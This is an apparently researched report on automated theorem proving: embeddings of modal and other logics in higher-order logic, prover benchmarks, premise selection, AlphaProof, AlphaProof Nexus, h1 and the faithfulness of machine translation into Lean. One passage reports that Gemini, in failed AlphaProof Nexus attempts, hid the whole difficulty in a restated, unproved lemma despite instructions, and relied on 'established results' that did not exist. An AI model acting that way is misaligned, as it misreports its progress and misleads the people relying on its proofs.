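Modal logics make up the largest part of the group's work. Leo-III, an automated prover for higher-order logic, supports more than 120 of them, as Steen and Benzmüller report in *Extensional Higher-Order Paramodulation in Leo-III*. The user names the logic at the top of the problem file, and the prover adds the right definitions. The group has also embedded logics of obligation, including one for duties that apply only under certain conditions. David Fuenmayor used that logic to formalize an argument in ethics by the philosopher Alan Gewirth.

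Free logic allows names that refer to nothing, such as 1/0. Its embedding in higher-order logic adds a predicate E for things that exist and restricts quantifiers to them, so "for all x, φ(x)" becomes ∀x (E(x) ⇒ φ(x)). Benzmüller and Dana Scott used this embedding to study axioms for category theory, in which two arrows have a composite only if one starts where the other ends. They used provers to work out which axioms depend on which.

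*A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2021) embeds a theory of how arguments defeat one another. Suppose b attacks a, and c attacks b. One can reasonably accept a and c together, because c defeats the only objection to a. If a new argument d then attacks c, c no longer defends a against b, and a is no longer acceptable. Logicians disagree about which sets of arguments one may accept, and Steen and Fuenmayor formalized nine answers and proved how they are related. This lets people describe defeasible reasoning in higher-order logic, although no theorem is ever withdrawn. "Given a, b and c, one may accept a" remains a theorem after d is added, so the user has to ask a new question about all four arguments.

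The most ambitious project formalizes Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, a metaphysical system that covers things such as numbers and fictional characters. *Logico-Pluralistic Exploration of Foundational Theories with Computers* (Benzmüller, 2022) describes how Daniel Kirchner formalized the theory in about 24,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, repaired a paradox and derived the natural numbers. In Zalta's theory, two propositions can differ even if they are true at exactly the same worlds. The embedding above represents propositions as functions from worlds to truth values, and in higher-order logic functions that agree on every argument are identical, so the theory needs a more elaborate embedding.

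### How well provers work on embedded logics

Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2022), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, compared general provers working on embeddings with provers written for modal logic. They took 580 problems from a standard library and made 15 versions of each, one for each combination of five modal logics and three rules about which individuals exist at which worlds. Adding 20 problems with several □ operators brought the total to 8,720. Each prover had 60 seconds per problem.

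The table shows results for the four logics that the best specialised provers support. D is suited to obligation. In M, R is reflexive. S4 also makes R transitive, and S5 adds symmetry to both properties. Each logic has 1,740 problems, some of which are not theorems. MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M are specialised provers, while Vampire and Nitpick worked on embeddings.

| Logic | Proved by MleanCoP | Proved by Vampire | Refuted by nanoCoP-M | Refuted by Nitpick |
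|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 558 | 540 | 738 | 961 |
| M | 727 | 710 | 397 | 626 |
| S4 | 908 | 843 | 299 | 491 |
| S5 | 1,145 | 1,252 | 172 | 307 |

MleanCoP proved slightly more theorems than Vampire in three of the logics, but Vampire proved more in S5, and Nitpick refuted far more false conjectures in all four. Embeddings cover all 15 standard modal systems, while the most versatile specialised prover supports only six. The two specialised provers contradicted each other on 11 problems, and the results from the embeddings suggested that nanoCoP-M was wrong.

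This result supports embeddings in general more than it supports higher-order logic in particular. Vampire's figures in the table come from an embedding in first-order logic, and Steen and colleagues found that the two kinds of embedding performed similarly overall. Embedding in first-order logic therefore works well for first-order modal problems. Higher-order logic has a clearer advantage when the embedded logic quantifies over properties. According to *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017), there was no practical prover for higher-order modal logic before these embeddings.

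### The strength of HOL, set theory and Lean

The HOL of existing proof assistants is weaker than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. HOL starts with infinitely many individuals, and its types then provide the sets of individuals, the sets of those sets, and so on, for any finite number of steps. In ZFC one can gather all these levels into a single set and build further sets from it. One can therefore build a model of HOL within ZFC and prove that HOL is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL can't prove this itself.

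This is a limit on what HOL can prove. HOL can still express the statement, which concerns whether any finite list of lines is a proof of a contradiction and can be coded as a claim about whole numbers. Users can also add axioms to supply the missing strength. The formalization of ordinal partition relations mentioned earlier did this with an Isabelle library that adds a type of sets satisfying the ZFC axioms.

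Lean is stronger still, because it has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. Each universe adds roughly as much strength as an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that any exist. SPaDE's *Universality in the Representation of Declarative Knowledge* explains that Lean and set theory are only approximately equivalent. Lean can interpret one version of set theory, but interpreting Lean takes another version with a stronger axiom of infinity. Jones plans to strengthen HOL's axiom of infinity for the same reason.

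### Tarski's theorem

In the 1930s Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, we could number its sentences, as Gödel did, and write a formula True(n) that holds if and only if n is the number of a true sentence. Gödel's method of self-reference would then yield a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(m), where m is L's own number. But by the definition of True, True(m) is also equivalent to L, so L would be true if and only if it were not.

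This rules out a single universal language in Jones's sense. HOL with a fixed infinite domain of individuals can be extended with a predicate that applies to exactly the true sentences of the original language. The extended language is still declarative, because each of its sentences is true or false, but any program that translated it into the original language would change the truth value of some sentences.

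A larger domain removes this obstacle. John Harrison met it when he used HOL Light to verify its own logic, work that Benzmüller cites as an example of deep embedding. Within HOL Light, Harrison proved that the logic is consistent if the axiom of infinity is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger infinite set.

### Jones's family of logics

Jones anticipates this problem. He thinks there is probably no single universal declarative language, and instead attributes universality to a family of logics indexed by the minimum size of their domains. For any language someone wants to translate, some member of the family should be strong enough.

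This deals with Lean and truth predicates, but it weakens the claim considerably. A knowledge base has to be written in a particular logic, and the thesis doesn't determine which one. Each stronger logic in the family also rests on a stronger axiom, which may be inconsistent even if the weaker logics are consistent. The risk is manageable, because theorems of a weaker logic remain theorems of the stronger ones. Contributors could therefore keep most of the knowledge base in a weak logic and use a stronger one only in the theories that need it.

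The thesis also doesn't single out higher-order logic, because set theory with ever stronger axioms of infinity forms a family of the same kind. Jones therefore has to justify choosing higher-order logic by its simplicity and its tools.

Another difficulty is that each member of the family has a domain of limited size, so none seems able to express a language about all sets, or about every member of the family at once. Jones could reply that no such language has a definite meaning, but philosophers of mathematics disagree about this.

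Jones also admits that nobody can prove his thesis formally. He compares it to Church's thesis, which identifies the informal idea of a mechanical procedure with what a Turing machine can compute. No proof can establish that a formal definition captures an informal idea, but Church's thesis gained credibility when several very different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent. Jones's thesis has less support, and he calls his draft of the argument "a mess".

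The embeddings by Benzmüller's group provide some support, although they are a less demanding test than the number of logics suggests. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* says their success is "actually not so surprising", because most logic textbooks already use an informal higher-order logic to explain what formulas mean. An embedding is that explanation written formally, so we should expect to be able to embed any logic already explained in mathematical terms. The embeddings provide little evidence about languages that nobody has explained this way, such as English.

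### Expressible and usable

An encoding can preserve meaning but still be awkward to use, as Steen and Fuenmayor found when they encoded arguments in HOL. They could define a type of all possible arguments, but a particular debate contains only some of these, and simple types can't pick out an arbitrary subset. They had to add the subset as an extra parameter to their definitions, so that two sets count as equal relative to a given debate. With dependent types, they could have made the subset part of the type.

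Algebra has many cases like this. The integers modulo n form a different structure for each n. In Lean, each can have its own type, just as lists of length n do. An Isabelle/HOL user typically works with a subset of a larger type and must repeatedly prove that results stay inside it. But dependent types have the drawbacks mentioned earlier, so which system is more convenient depends on the subject.

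Embeddings can also make proofs harder to read. Once a prover unfolds the definitions, a proof about necessity becomes a proof about worlds and R. Benzmüller could avoid this by hiding the definitions and letting provers use only the axioms and rules of the embedded logic. The provers proved several simple formulas this way, but they could prove another only with the definitions. He also concedes that his methods still require too much knowledge of Isabelle for non-experts to use them.

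Reusing a theorem in another logic also takes extra work. In plain HOL, "0 + x = x for every x" is either true or false. In an embedded modal logic, the same statement is a function from worlds to truth values, and someone has to prove that the first version implies the second. This is easy for one theorem about numbers, but a knowledge base with a hundred embedded logics would need many such proofs, and some would be hard.

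The choice of encoding also affects how many proofs a machine can find. In Benzmüller's experiments, provers proved 36 of 38 statements with the lightest shallow embedding, 34 with one that spells out every part of the model in every formula, and 33 with the deep embedding, though he considers the test too small to be conclusive. Leo-III's developers first encoded S5 by requiring R to be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. They later made every world accessible from every other, which yields exactly the same theorems but removes most of the reasoning about R. Leo-III then did much better on S5 problems.

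Removing types also reduces the number of problems provers solve. GRUNGE translated theorems from the HOL4 library into several formats, some first-order and some higher-order. Leo-III did best on the richest format, which keeps type variables, solving over 90% of the problems that any prover solved in any format. The best result in any other format was about 25% lower.

More expressive languages don't always help, though. *An Encoding of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks into Higher-Order Logic* (Martina and Steen, 2023) points out that programs for propositional logic are quite efficient at finding acceptable sets in very large collections of arguments. Someone with 10,000 arguments to sort out would probably be better off using propositional logic. These programs can't prove general theorems about argumentation, however, which is what higher-order logic is for.

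Higher-order logic also creates a search problem of its own. Löb's axiom, □(□p ⊃ p) ⊃ □p, comes from the logic of provability. If it is valid for every p, then R must be transitive. The proof takes only a few lines if one chooses the right p for each world w:

p = λv. (R(w, v) ∧ ∀u (R(v, u) ⇒ R(w, u)))

The provers in Benzmüller's experiments proved several other facts about Löb's axiom, but they failed whenever they had to derive transitivity, apparently because they couldn't find a property like this one. A first-order prover only has to find the right objects to substitute for its variables, while a higher-order prover may also have to find the right property among infinitely many.

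## Can proof search cope with a very large knowledge base?

A higher-order prover can fail even on a problem with only a few axioms, because it has to guess the right property. In a knowledge base with a million entries, it also has to find the right facts among entries that are nearly all irrelevant to any particular question.

If a proof needs five facts from a base of 1,000,000, there are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose them. A program can first narrow the base to the 1,000 most promising facts, which leaves about 8 × 10¹² ways, but it may discard a fact the proof needs. If it keeps each needed fact independently with probability 0.95, it keeps all five about 77% of the time. For a proof that needs twenty facts, this falls to 36%.

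Irrelevant facts slow provers down, though less than these counts suggest, because provers don't try the sets one at a time. As *Mechanical Mathematicians* explains, many of the best provers assume that the theorem is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Most of these consequences come from combining two statements. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million, and each new consequence can pair with all the others.

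### Premise selection and hammers

The usual remedy is premise selection, which means picking out the few facts likely to matter before the search begins. Many proof assistants have a tool called a hammer that does this and then passes the problem to automated provers:

1. The hammer ranks the facts in the library by how likely they are to help, and keeps perhaps a few hundred.
2. It translates these facts and the goal into a language the provers can read, usually first-order logic.
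3. The provers search for a proof, typically for seconds or minutes.
4. If one of them succeeds, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant, where the kernel checks it.

The last step is usually much easier than the search, because the prover's output shows the few facts it used. This step also removes the need to trust the translation or the provers. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, plan to use hammers in Lean on the many small proofs that come up when programmers verify ordinary code.

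One of the simplest ways to rank facts, the nearest-neighbours method, finds the earlier theorems that most resemble the new one and suggests the facts used in their proofs. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) point out in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* that when a method scores each fact separately, the top of its list may contain several slight variants of one fact and miss another that would complement it. A neural network that considers the candidates together can avoid some of this, but it is slow, so the team used nearest neighbours to find 512 candidates and the network to choose among them. This led to 1,089 proofs, compared with 870 for nearest neighbours alone.

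The team also used a weighted harmonic mean to combine rankings from different methods, so a fact stays near the top if even one method ranks it highly. For example, if two methods with equal weight rank a fact first and hundredth, its combined score is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or about 2, whereas the ordinary average would be 50.5.

### Experiments on the Mizar library

Researchers have tested these methods on Mizar's library since 2003, when Urban released software that translates it into first-order logic. In *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) ran a collection of provers for 30 seconds per theorem on a machine with 14 processors. The provers found proofs for about 40% of the nearly 58,000 theorems without human help. Ten years later, Jakubův and colleagues reached 58.4% on the same version of the library with the same processor time.

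Much of their work went into ENIGMA, an extension of the prover E that learns which statement to process next. After each successful search, the statements used in the proof become positive examples, and the other statements E processed become negative ones. The team trained new models on these examples, used the models to find more proofs, and repeated this for months. By the end they had trained on more than three million proofs.

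Having to choose the facts still reduced the number of theorems proved. With 30 seconds per theorem, the best single methods proved 56.4% when given the facts from the human proof, but only 40% when they had to choose from the library. On theorems outside the training set, the top 100 facts in the best ranking included about 91.5% of those needed. If each needed fact independently had that chance of being in the top 100, all the facts for a five-fact proof would be there only about 64% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, because many theorems have several proofs that use different facts.

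A growing knowledge base also keeps introducing new terms. ENIGMA handles these well because its models represent symbols only by how statements use them, not by name. On 13,370 theorems from articles added later, the best method beat the standard version of E by 58.2%, slightly more than its 56.1% advantage on the library it was trained on.

Provers can therefore handle a fairly large library, but a universal knowledge base would be much larger. According to *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), the translated Mizar library consisted of 57,882 theorems and about 90,000 other formulas, which makes it roughly a seventh the size of a knowledge base with a million entries. The test was also easier than open-ended use in that people had already proved every theorem from earlier entries, whereas an open question may need lemmas that nobody has written.

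### What higher-order logic adds to the search

Mizar's library suits first-order provers, but libraries in higher-order logic use λ-expressions constantly. Consider a simple fact about sums, with i running from 1 to n:

Σ(i² + 2i + 1) = Σi² + Σ2i + Σ1

In higher-order logic, Σ takes a function such as λi. i² as an argument. A first-order translation must build each function from a few fixed components called combinators, and the prover needs extra equations to evaluate them. *Mechanical Mathematicians* reports that first-order provers can't prove this fact in a reasonable time because the translation is too cluttered. Hammers that depend on such translations almost always fail when a proof needs higher-order reasoning.

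A prover can avoid the translation by working with λ-expressions directly, but this makes unification harder. Unification means making two expressions identical by choosing values for their variables, and provers do it constantly. In first-order logic, f(x) and f(y) match whenever x and y have the same value, so replacing y with x covers every case. For any two first-order expressions, an algorithm can find a most general match like this one or report that there is none.

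If h is a variable that ranges over functions, h(f(a)) and f(h(a)) can be matched in infinitely many ways. Both become f(a) if h returns its argument unchanged, f(f(a)) if h applies f once, f(f(f(a))) if h applies f twice, and so on. No single substitution covers exactly these cases. Worse, no program can always determine whether two higher-order expressions have any match.

Functions also interfere with the main way first-order provers skip steps, which is to order expressions roughly by size and replace larger ones with smaller ones, making many other steps unnecessary. In higher-order logic, an expression can change completely when the prover evaluates a function inside it, so no ordering works in all cases.

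λ-superposition, the method behind the prover Zipperposition, applies the first-order rules only where the ordering is reliable and adds new rules for other cases. For example, it doesn't use the equation g = f directly to turn g(a) into f(a). It first derives g(x) = f(x) for every x and uses that equation instead. To deal with endless lists of matches, its unification algorithm regularly pauses so that the prover can work on something else. The fact about sums now takes only two steps with the rule Σ(f(i) + g(i)) = Σf(i) + Σg(i). The first step combines Σi² and Σ2i into Σ(i² + 2i), and the second brings in the 1.

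Zipperposition won the higher-order division of a major prover competition in 2021. It also beat the other higher-order provers on 5,000 problems from a proof assistant's library, in a study that some of its developers co-wrote. They acknowledge that such provers still automate only what a mathematician would consider easy.

### Boolos's curious inference

The extra difficulty can be worth it because some higher-order proofs are so much shorter, as in George Boolos's example. It has five premises, which hold for all x, y and n. They concern a starting object 1, a function s that gives the next object, a function f and a property d:

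- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(y)) = s(s(f(1, y)))
- f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))
- d(1)
- d(x) ⇒ d(s(x))

The conclusion is d(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

The obvious proof starts with d(1) and uses the last premise to derive d(2), d(3) and so on up to d(f(5, 5)). But f grows extremely fast. On the natural numbers, f(1, n) is 2n, f(2, n) is 2ⁿ, and f(3, 5) already has 19,729 digits. f(5, 5) is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual kind of first-order prover would need a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5).

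A higher-order proof can instead talk about sets. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and the proof needs four steps:

1. For every y in N, f(1, y) is in N. This holds for y = 1, because f(1, 1) = s(1). If it holds for y, it also holds for s(y), because f(1, s(y)) is s(s(f(1, y))).
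2. If f(x, y) is in N for every y in N, the same is true with s(x) in place of x. First, f(s(x), 1) = s(1), which is in N. If f(s(x), y) is in N, then so is f(s(x), s(y)), because it equals f(x, f(s(x), y)) and f(x, ·) never leads out of N.
3. Starting from step 1 and applying step 2 four times shows that f(5, y) is in N for every y in N. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5).
4. By the last two premises, the objects with property d form an inductive set, so every member of N has property d. Therefore d(f(5, 5)).

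Benzmüller and his co-authors gave this problem to five higher-order provers, with a limit of 300 seconds of processor time. None could solve it unaided. The team then added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for the statement that f(x, y) belongs to N. With these, E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When the team combined the two definitions into one, E found a proof in 0.3 seconds, but the others all failed.

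The provers surprised the team by working out lemmas much like steps 1 and 2 by themselves, but they couldn't decide which concepts to define. Provers of this kind avoid inventing concepts because there are infinitely many to choose from, but this also rules out some very short proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues think a general recipe could handle similar problems. When a problem defines a function by recursion, the prover would automatically define the smallest inductive set and the claim that the function stays inside it.

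A large knowledge base would help with part of this, since it would almost certainly contain a definition of the natural numbers, which the prover would only have to select. The prover would still have to write the second definition, because it is about this particular f.

### Is a formal theory like a board game?

Jones hopes neural networks will learn to make such choices by exploring a theory on their own, as AlphaZero learned chess. In SPaDE's *Seminal Insights*, he even calls perfect-information spaces and formal theories equivalent.

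He is right that a game can be a theory. One can define the rules of Go in higher-order logic, and "Black can force a win from this position" then becomes a statement to prove. But the comparison only helps a prover if searching for a proof is also like playing a game, and those two activities differ a great deal.

A Go player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, while a prover has infinitely many options. If the rules forbid repeating a position, a Go game must also end, and we can calculate an upper limit on its length before play starts. No program can calculate such a limit for the shortest proof of every theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any statement is provable by checking all proofs up to that length, but provability is undecidable.

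A program that plays Go against itself also learns something from every game, because one side wins. A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the prover was one step from success or the statement has no proof. To learn steadily, a prover needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and the rules of logic don't supply them.

AlphaProof is the best-known attempt to overcome these differences. In its version of the game, a position is the list of goals still to prove in Lean, and a move is a tactic, which Lean runs to produce the next position. AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is, and a tree search explores the best positions.

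Thomas Hubert and his DeepMind colleagues described AlphaProof's training in *Nature* in 2025. The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. AlphaProof then practised by reinforcement learning on millions of formal statements, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics problems. Even a mistranslated problem can be good practice, because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of the resulting formal statement. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on those.

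*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that AlphaProof, with a separate program for geometry, performed at silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Jones is therefore right that a prover can improve through practice with only a checker to judge it. But AlphaProof is no evidence that this works without training data, because both its initial skill and its problems came from human mathematics.

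### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

DeepMind later combined AlphaProof with a general language model in AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system on open problems. A user supplies a Lean file with a blank where the proof should go. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, Lean returns error messages, and Gemini revises the proof. If a session fails, Gemini adds notes to the file for the next one. In the full version, Gemini can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and several copies of Gemini share a pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these partial proofs using Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players.

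Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, shows how the parts work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let B be the corresponding numbers in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether, for all large enough n, the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to n. Gemini set out to prove that the answer was no and divided the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one of them. Gemini split the remaining one into three simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved the rest.

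The full version solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each, not counting what DeepMind spent on the 344 it failed to solve. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (8.9%).

The team then tried simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and the basic version solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the others. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor the basic version with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

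This comparison favours the full version, because the team chose the nine problems that the full version had already solved. The basic version might have solved some of the other 344. AlphaProof's score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the team ran it only as a tree search, apparently without the extra training on variants, and because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a newer model. Even so, the result is awkward for Jones, since a general model with feedback from Lean succeeded where a specialist trained by practice did not.

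### A general model in a simple loop

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) took the simple approach further. Their program, h1, lets a general language model edit a Lean file, shows it the errors after every edit and gives it tools for searching Mathlib. If the submitted proof fails the final check, the model writes a summary of what it has learned and continues from the current file. h1 has no instruction for the model to make a plan or divide the problem into lemmas.

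The table shows h1's results using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Putnam problems and GPT-5.6 Sol on the others. The first four tests had one run per problem.

| Test | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Past Putnam competitions for undergraduates | 672 | 670 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| Algebra at the level of PhD exams or harder | 100 | 90 |
| Research conjectures that people have already settled | 100 | 78 |
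| Research conjectures listed as open | 236 | 8 |

The models may have seen informal solutions to many of the older problems during training, so the results on the 2026 olympiad and the open conjectures are more informative. Such exposure may explain part of the drop from 78% on settled conjectures to about 3% on open ones, but open problems are probably also harder on average, since nobody has solved them.

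The simple loop often cost less than more elaborate systems. Numina-Lean-Agent, one of several systems to solve all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, needed a special workflow and a $1,000 budget for the hardest one. GPT-5.2 solved the same problem in h1 for $81.52. On five of DeepMind's Erdős problems, h1 did at least as well as the full AlphaProof Nexus at lower cost, using the same language model. Five problems are too few to show that the simple loop is cheaper in general.

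Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best partial proofs for a sample of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve. Gemini had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean did not accept any of these as finished proofs.

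Proof length is another limit. The longest proof h1 produced was 7,124 lines long, and its longest successful attempt took 95 hours. By comparison, Barrett and colleagues report that verifying seL4, a secure operating-system kernel, took more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof in Isabelle. The comparison is rough because that project consisted of many separate theorems, but it suggests that large verification projects are still well beyond a single run.

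### When a larger library helps

Language models have changed the premise-selection problem. A hammer chooses all its facts before the search begins, and the search may fail if a needed fact is missing. A model in h1 can search Mathlib whenever it needs a fact, recall a standard result from its training, or prove a missing lemma itself. It can also write new definitions, which the provers couldn't do on Boolos's problem. The calculation that gave 77% therefore doesn't apply to it directly. Good access to the library still matters, and Moalla and colleagues found that an efficient connection to Lean largely determined how many problems a model solved and at what cost.

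A larger library probably helps these systems more than it hinders them. AlphaProof Nexus had most of its successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature. Barrett and colleagues want to build a similar library for computer science, partly because AI systems can't apply their skill in formal proof to ordinary software until Lean has the concepts needed to describe that software.

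But Mathlib is carefully curated. A base that included every published paper would contain many slight variants of the same theorem, and these mislead the simpler methods of premise selection. A language model's search tools might have the same trouble, and we can't tell from good results on Mathlib whether they would.

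## Can human knowledge be translated into logic faithfully?

A knowledge base that covered all published mathematics, let alone the rest of human knowledge, would be far too large for people to curate as they do Mathlib, so AI systems would have to translate most of it from books and papers. A kernel would check the proofs, but not whether the translated definitions and theorems mean the same as the originals.

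### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes:

∀n [(Even(n) ∧ n > 2) ⇒ ∃p ∃q (Prime(p) ∧ Prime(q) ∧ p + q = n)]

Suppose a translator leaves out the condition that q is prime:

∀n [(Even(n) ∧ n > 2) ⇒ ∃p ∃q (Prime(p) ∧ p + q = n)]

This has a one-line proof. Let p be 2 and q be n − 2. Then p is prime and p + q = n. The kernel accepts the proof because it is valid, and a prover running unattended would report that it had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

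A careful reader will notice the condition missing from the second formula, but an error in a definition is harder to spot. If someone defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, the first formula still looks correct, but 1 now counts as a prime. Prime factorization is then no longer unique, since 6 is both 2 · 3 and 1 · 2 · 3. To be sure what a formal theorem means, a reader has to check the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on.

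### Statements, proofs and theories

Min and colleagues distinguish between translating a statement, a proof and a whole theory, and faithfulness matters differently in each.

Translating a statement means turning one sentence into one formula, usually with definitions already in a library. The main risk is a wrong formula, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

Translating a proof means turning a particular informal argument into steps that a kernel accepts. Ordinary theorem proving is easier in one respect, because any valid proof will do. A referee checking whether a published argument works needs a faithful translation of it, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not.

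Translating a theory also means translating its axioms, definitions and notation, where the kernel gives the least protection against mistakes. A definition has no proof, so the kernel can only check that it is well formed, and the faulty definition of a prime passes this check.

### One sentence, several translations

Outside mathematics there may be no single right translation to aim for. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

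- ∀x (Student(x) ⇒ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) ⇒ PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) ⇒ ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three formulas are defensible, but they support different questions. PassedSomeExam cannot record which exam a student passed, and only the formula with Grade can record grades. The best choice depends on what other sentences the knowledge base will contain, which the translator may not know yet.

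A formula also doesn't determine what its symbols mean. If we rename Student to P and Exam to Q, the logic stays the same. Brunello and colleagues therefore argue that a complete translation should include any background axioms and a vocabulary that describes each symbol in ordinary language. They found no work that directly evaluates the choice of vocabulary.

Many researchers test translations indirectly. They translate premises and a conclusion, then check whether a prover's result matches human judgment about whether the conclusion follows. Wrong formulas can pass this test. For example, a program that translates "sleeps" as "barks" throughout still gets a valid inference from "All cats sleep" and "Tom is a cat" to "Tom sleeps."

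### Testing whether two formulas agree

In mathematics, researchers often check a machine's formula against one written by an expert, which assumes that the expert got it right. According to Min and colleagues, a team led by Auguste Poiroux found mistakes in 118 of the 371 problems (31.8%) in ProofNet, a widely used set of undergraduate mathematics problems. PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems, has needed at least 58 corrections (8.6%) since its release in November 2024. People wrote both sets by hand, so faithful translation was already difficult before AI systems attempted it.

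Even with a correct reference formula, it is hard to decide whether another formula means the same thing. Requiring identical text is too strict, since "every n has property P" and "no n lacks property P" are equivalent. Requiring equivalence by logic alone is also too strict, since proving that "x is a square" is equivalent to "x is both a rectangle and a rhombus" requires the definitions of geometry.

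The obvious remedy, letting a prover use the whole background theory to prove P ⇔ Q, makes all theorems equivalent. If P and Q are both theorems, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, the prover can prove each one separately, and P ⇔ Q follows because both sides are true. The test would then accept either theorem as a correct translation of the other.

A useful test has to restrict how much the prover may do. The strictest option is to let Lean only unfold definitions and compute. It can then confirm that m + 0 is m, which is true by definition, but not that 0 + m is m, which needs the induction proof from the start of this report. Poiroux and colleagues built a more permissive checker, BEq+, which adds some simple calculation tactics but forbids general proof search. In their test, 98.0% of the pairs that BEq+ marked as equivalent were equivalent (its precision), and it identified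 48.3% of the equivalent pairs (its recall). Unfolding definitions alone had 100% precision but only 30.9% recall.

A pass from BEq+ was therefore strong evidence of a correct translation in that test, but a failure meant little because more than half of the correct translations failed. Some pairs of statements with different meanings still pass. For example, n · 1 = n and n + 0 = n are about different operations, but the permitted tactics can prove both and therefore prove them equivalent.

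Min and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct limit on how far a translation may simplify the original statement. Their example is a statement that a certain integral is greater than 0. The integral equals 1/4, so one could simplify the statement to 1/4 > 0. Most people would reject that as a translation, although someone who could do the integral in their head might find the two equally obvious.

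### How often machine translations are right

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks the intended theorem into smaller consequences, called shadows. If the theorem is that A implies both B and C, the shadows might be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A machine's version passes if it implies each shadow and the shadows together imply it. A version that omits C fails because it doesn't imply "A implies C", and a version with an extra claim fails because the shadows don't imply that claim. The proofs of these implications are written in advance, and most take a single step, which presumably leaves little room for proving the version and the shadows separately instead of deriving one from the other.

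The team used this test on 178 problems at postgraduate level or above. For each problem, an AI system had to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching and compiling, produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of its answers passed the shadow test.

The team also asked two mathematicians to judge the accepted code from six AI setups, and they found that only 17.8% of it expressed the intended theorem. The shadow test matched the mathematicians' judgments 98.8% of the time. BEq+ did much worse than in its original test, with 40.0% precision and 18.6% recall, partly because it checks only the final statement and not the supporting definitions. A panel of three language models did worse still, with 23.5% precision and 9.3% recall.

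Stronger models have come out since, so the 11.2% is probably out of date. The gap between code that compiles and code that means the right thing also depends heavily on the material. On ProofNet, where most statements are short and have one conclusion, the gap averaged only 2.1 percentage points across 16 models.

The weakness of the language-model panel matters because many published scores depend on such judges. In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate statements into Lean. With eight attempts per problem, it produced a translation that compiled for 88.06% of problems, and one that compiled and had the right meaning, as judged by a language model, for 72.37%. Han and colleagues' panel was fairly reliable on ProofNet, so MathForm's scores on easier problems may be about right. Its 37% on the hardest set, which covers advanced algebra, is much less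 certain.

### From 25,000 lines to 13 million

Despite these scores, AI systems have formalized enormous proofs over the past year. This was possible partly because people gave the systems a lot of help, and partly because one can trust a formal proof without trusting everything in it.

Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., wrote most of the statements and proofs in the three-week formalization of the strong prime number theorem, while people planned the work and reviewed the key lemmas. Math, Inc. says the formalization has about 25,000 lines of Lean and roughly 1,100 theorems and definitions. Loeffler and Stoll mention a 2024 Isabelle proof of a comparable result, so Gauss's formalization was probably not the first across all proof assistants.

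Poiroux, who helped found Math, Inc., invited comments on the code in an online forum for Lean users. One early reply in the thread, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), remarked on the "monster proof bodies". Very long proofs are valid but difficult to read, reuse or repair.

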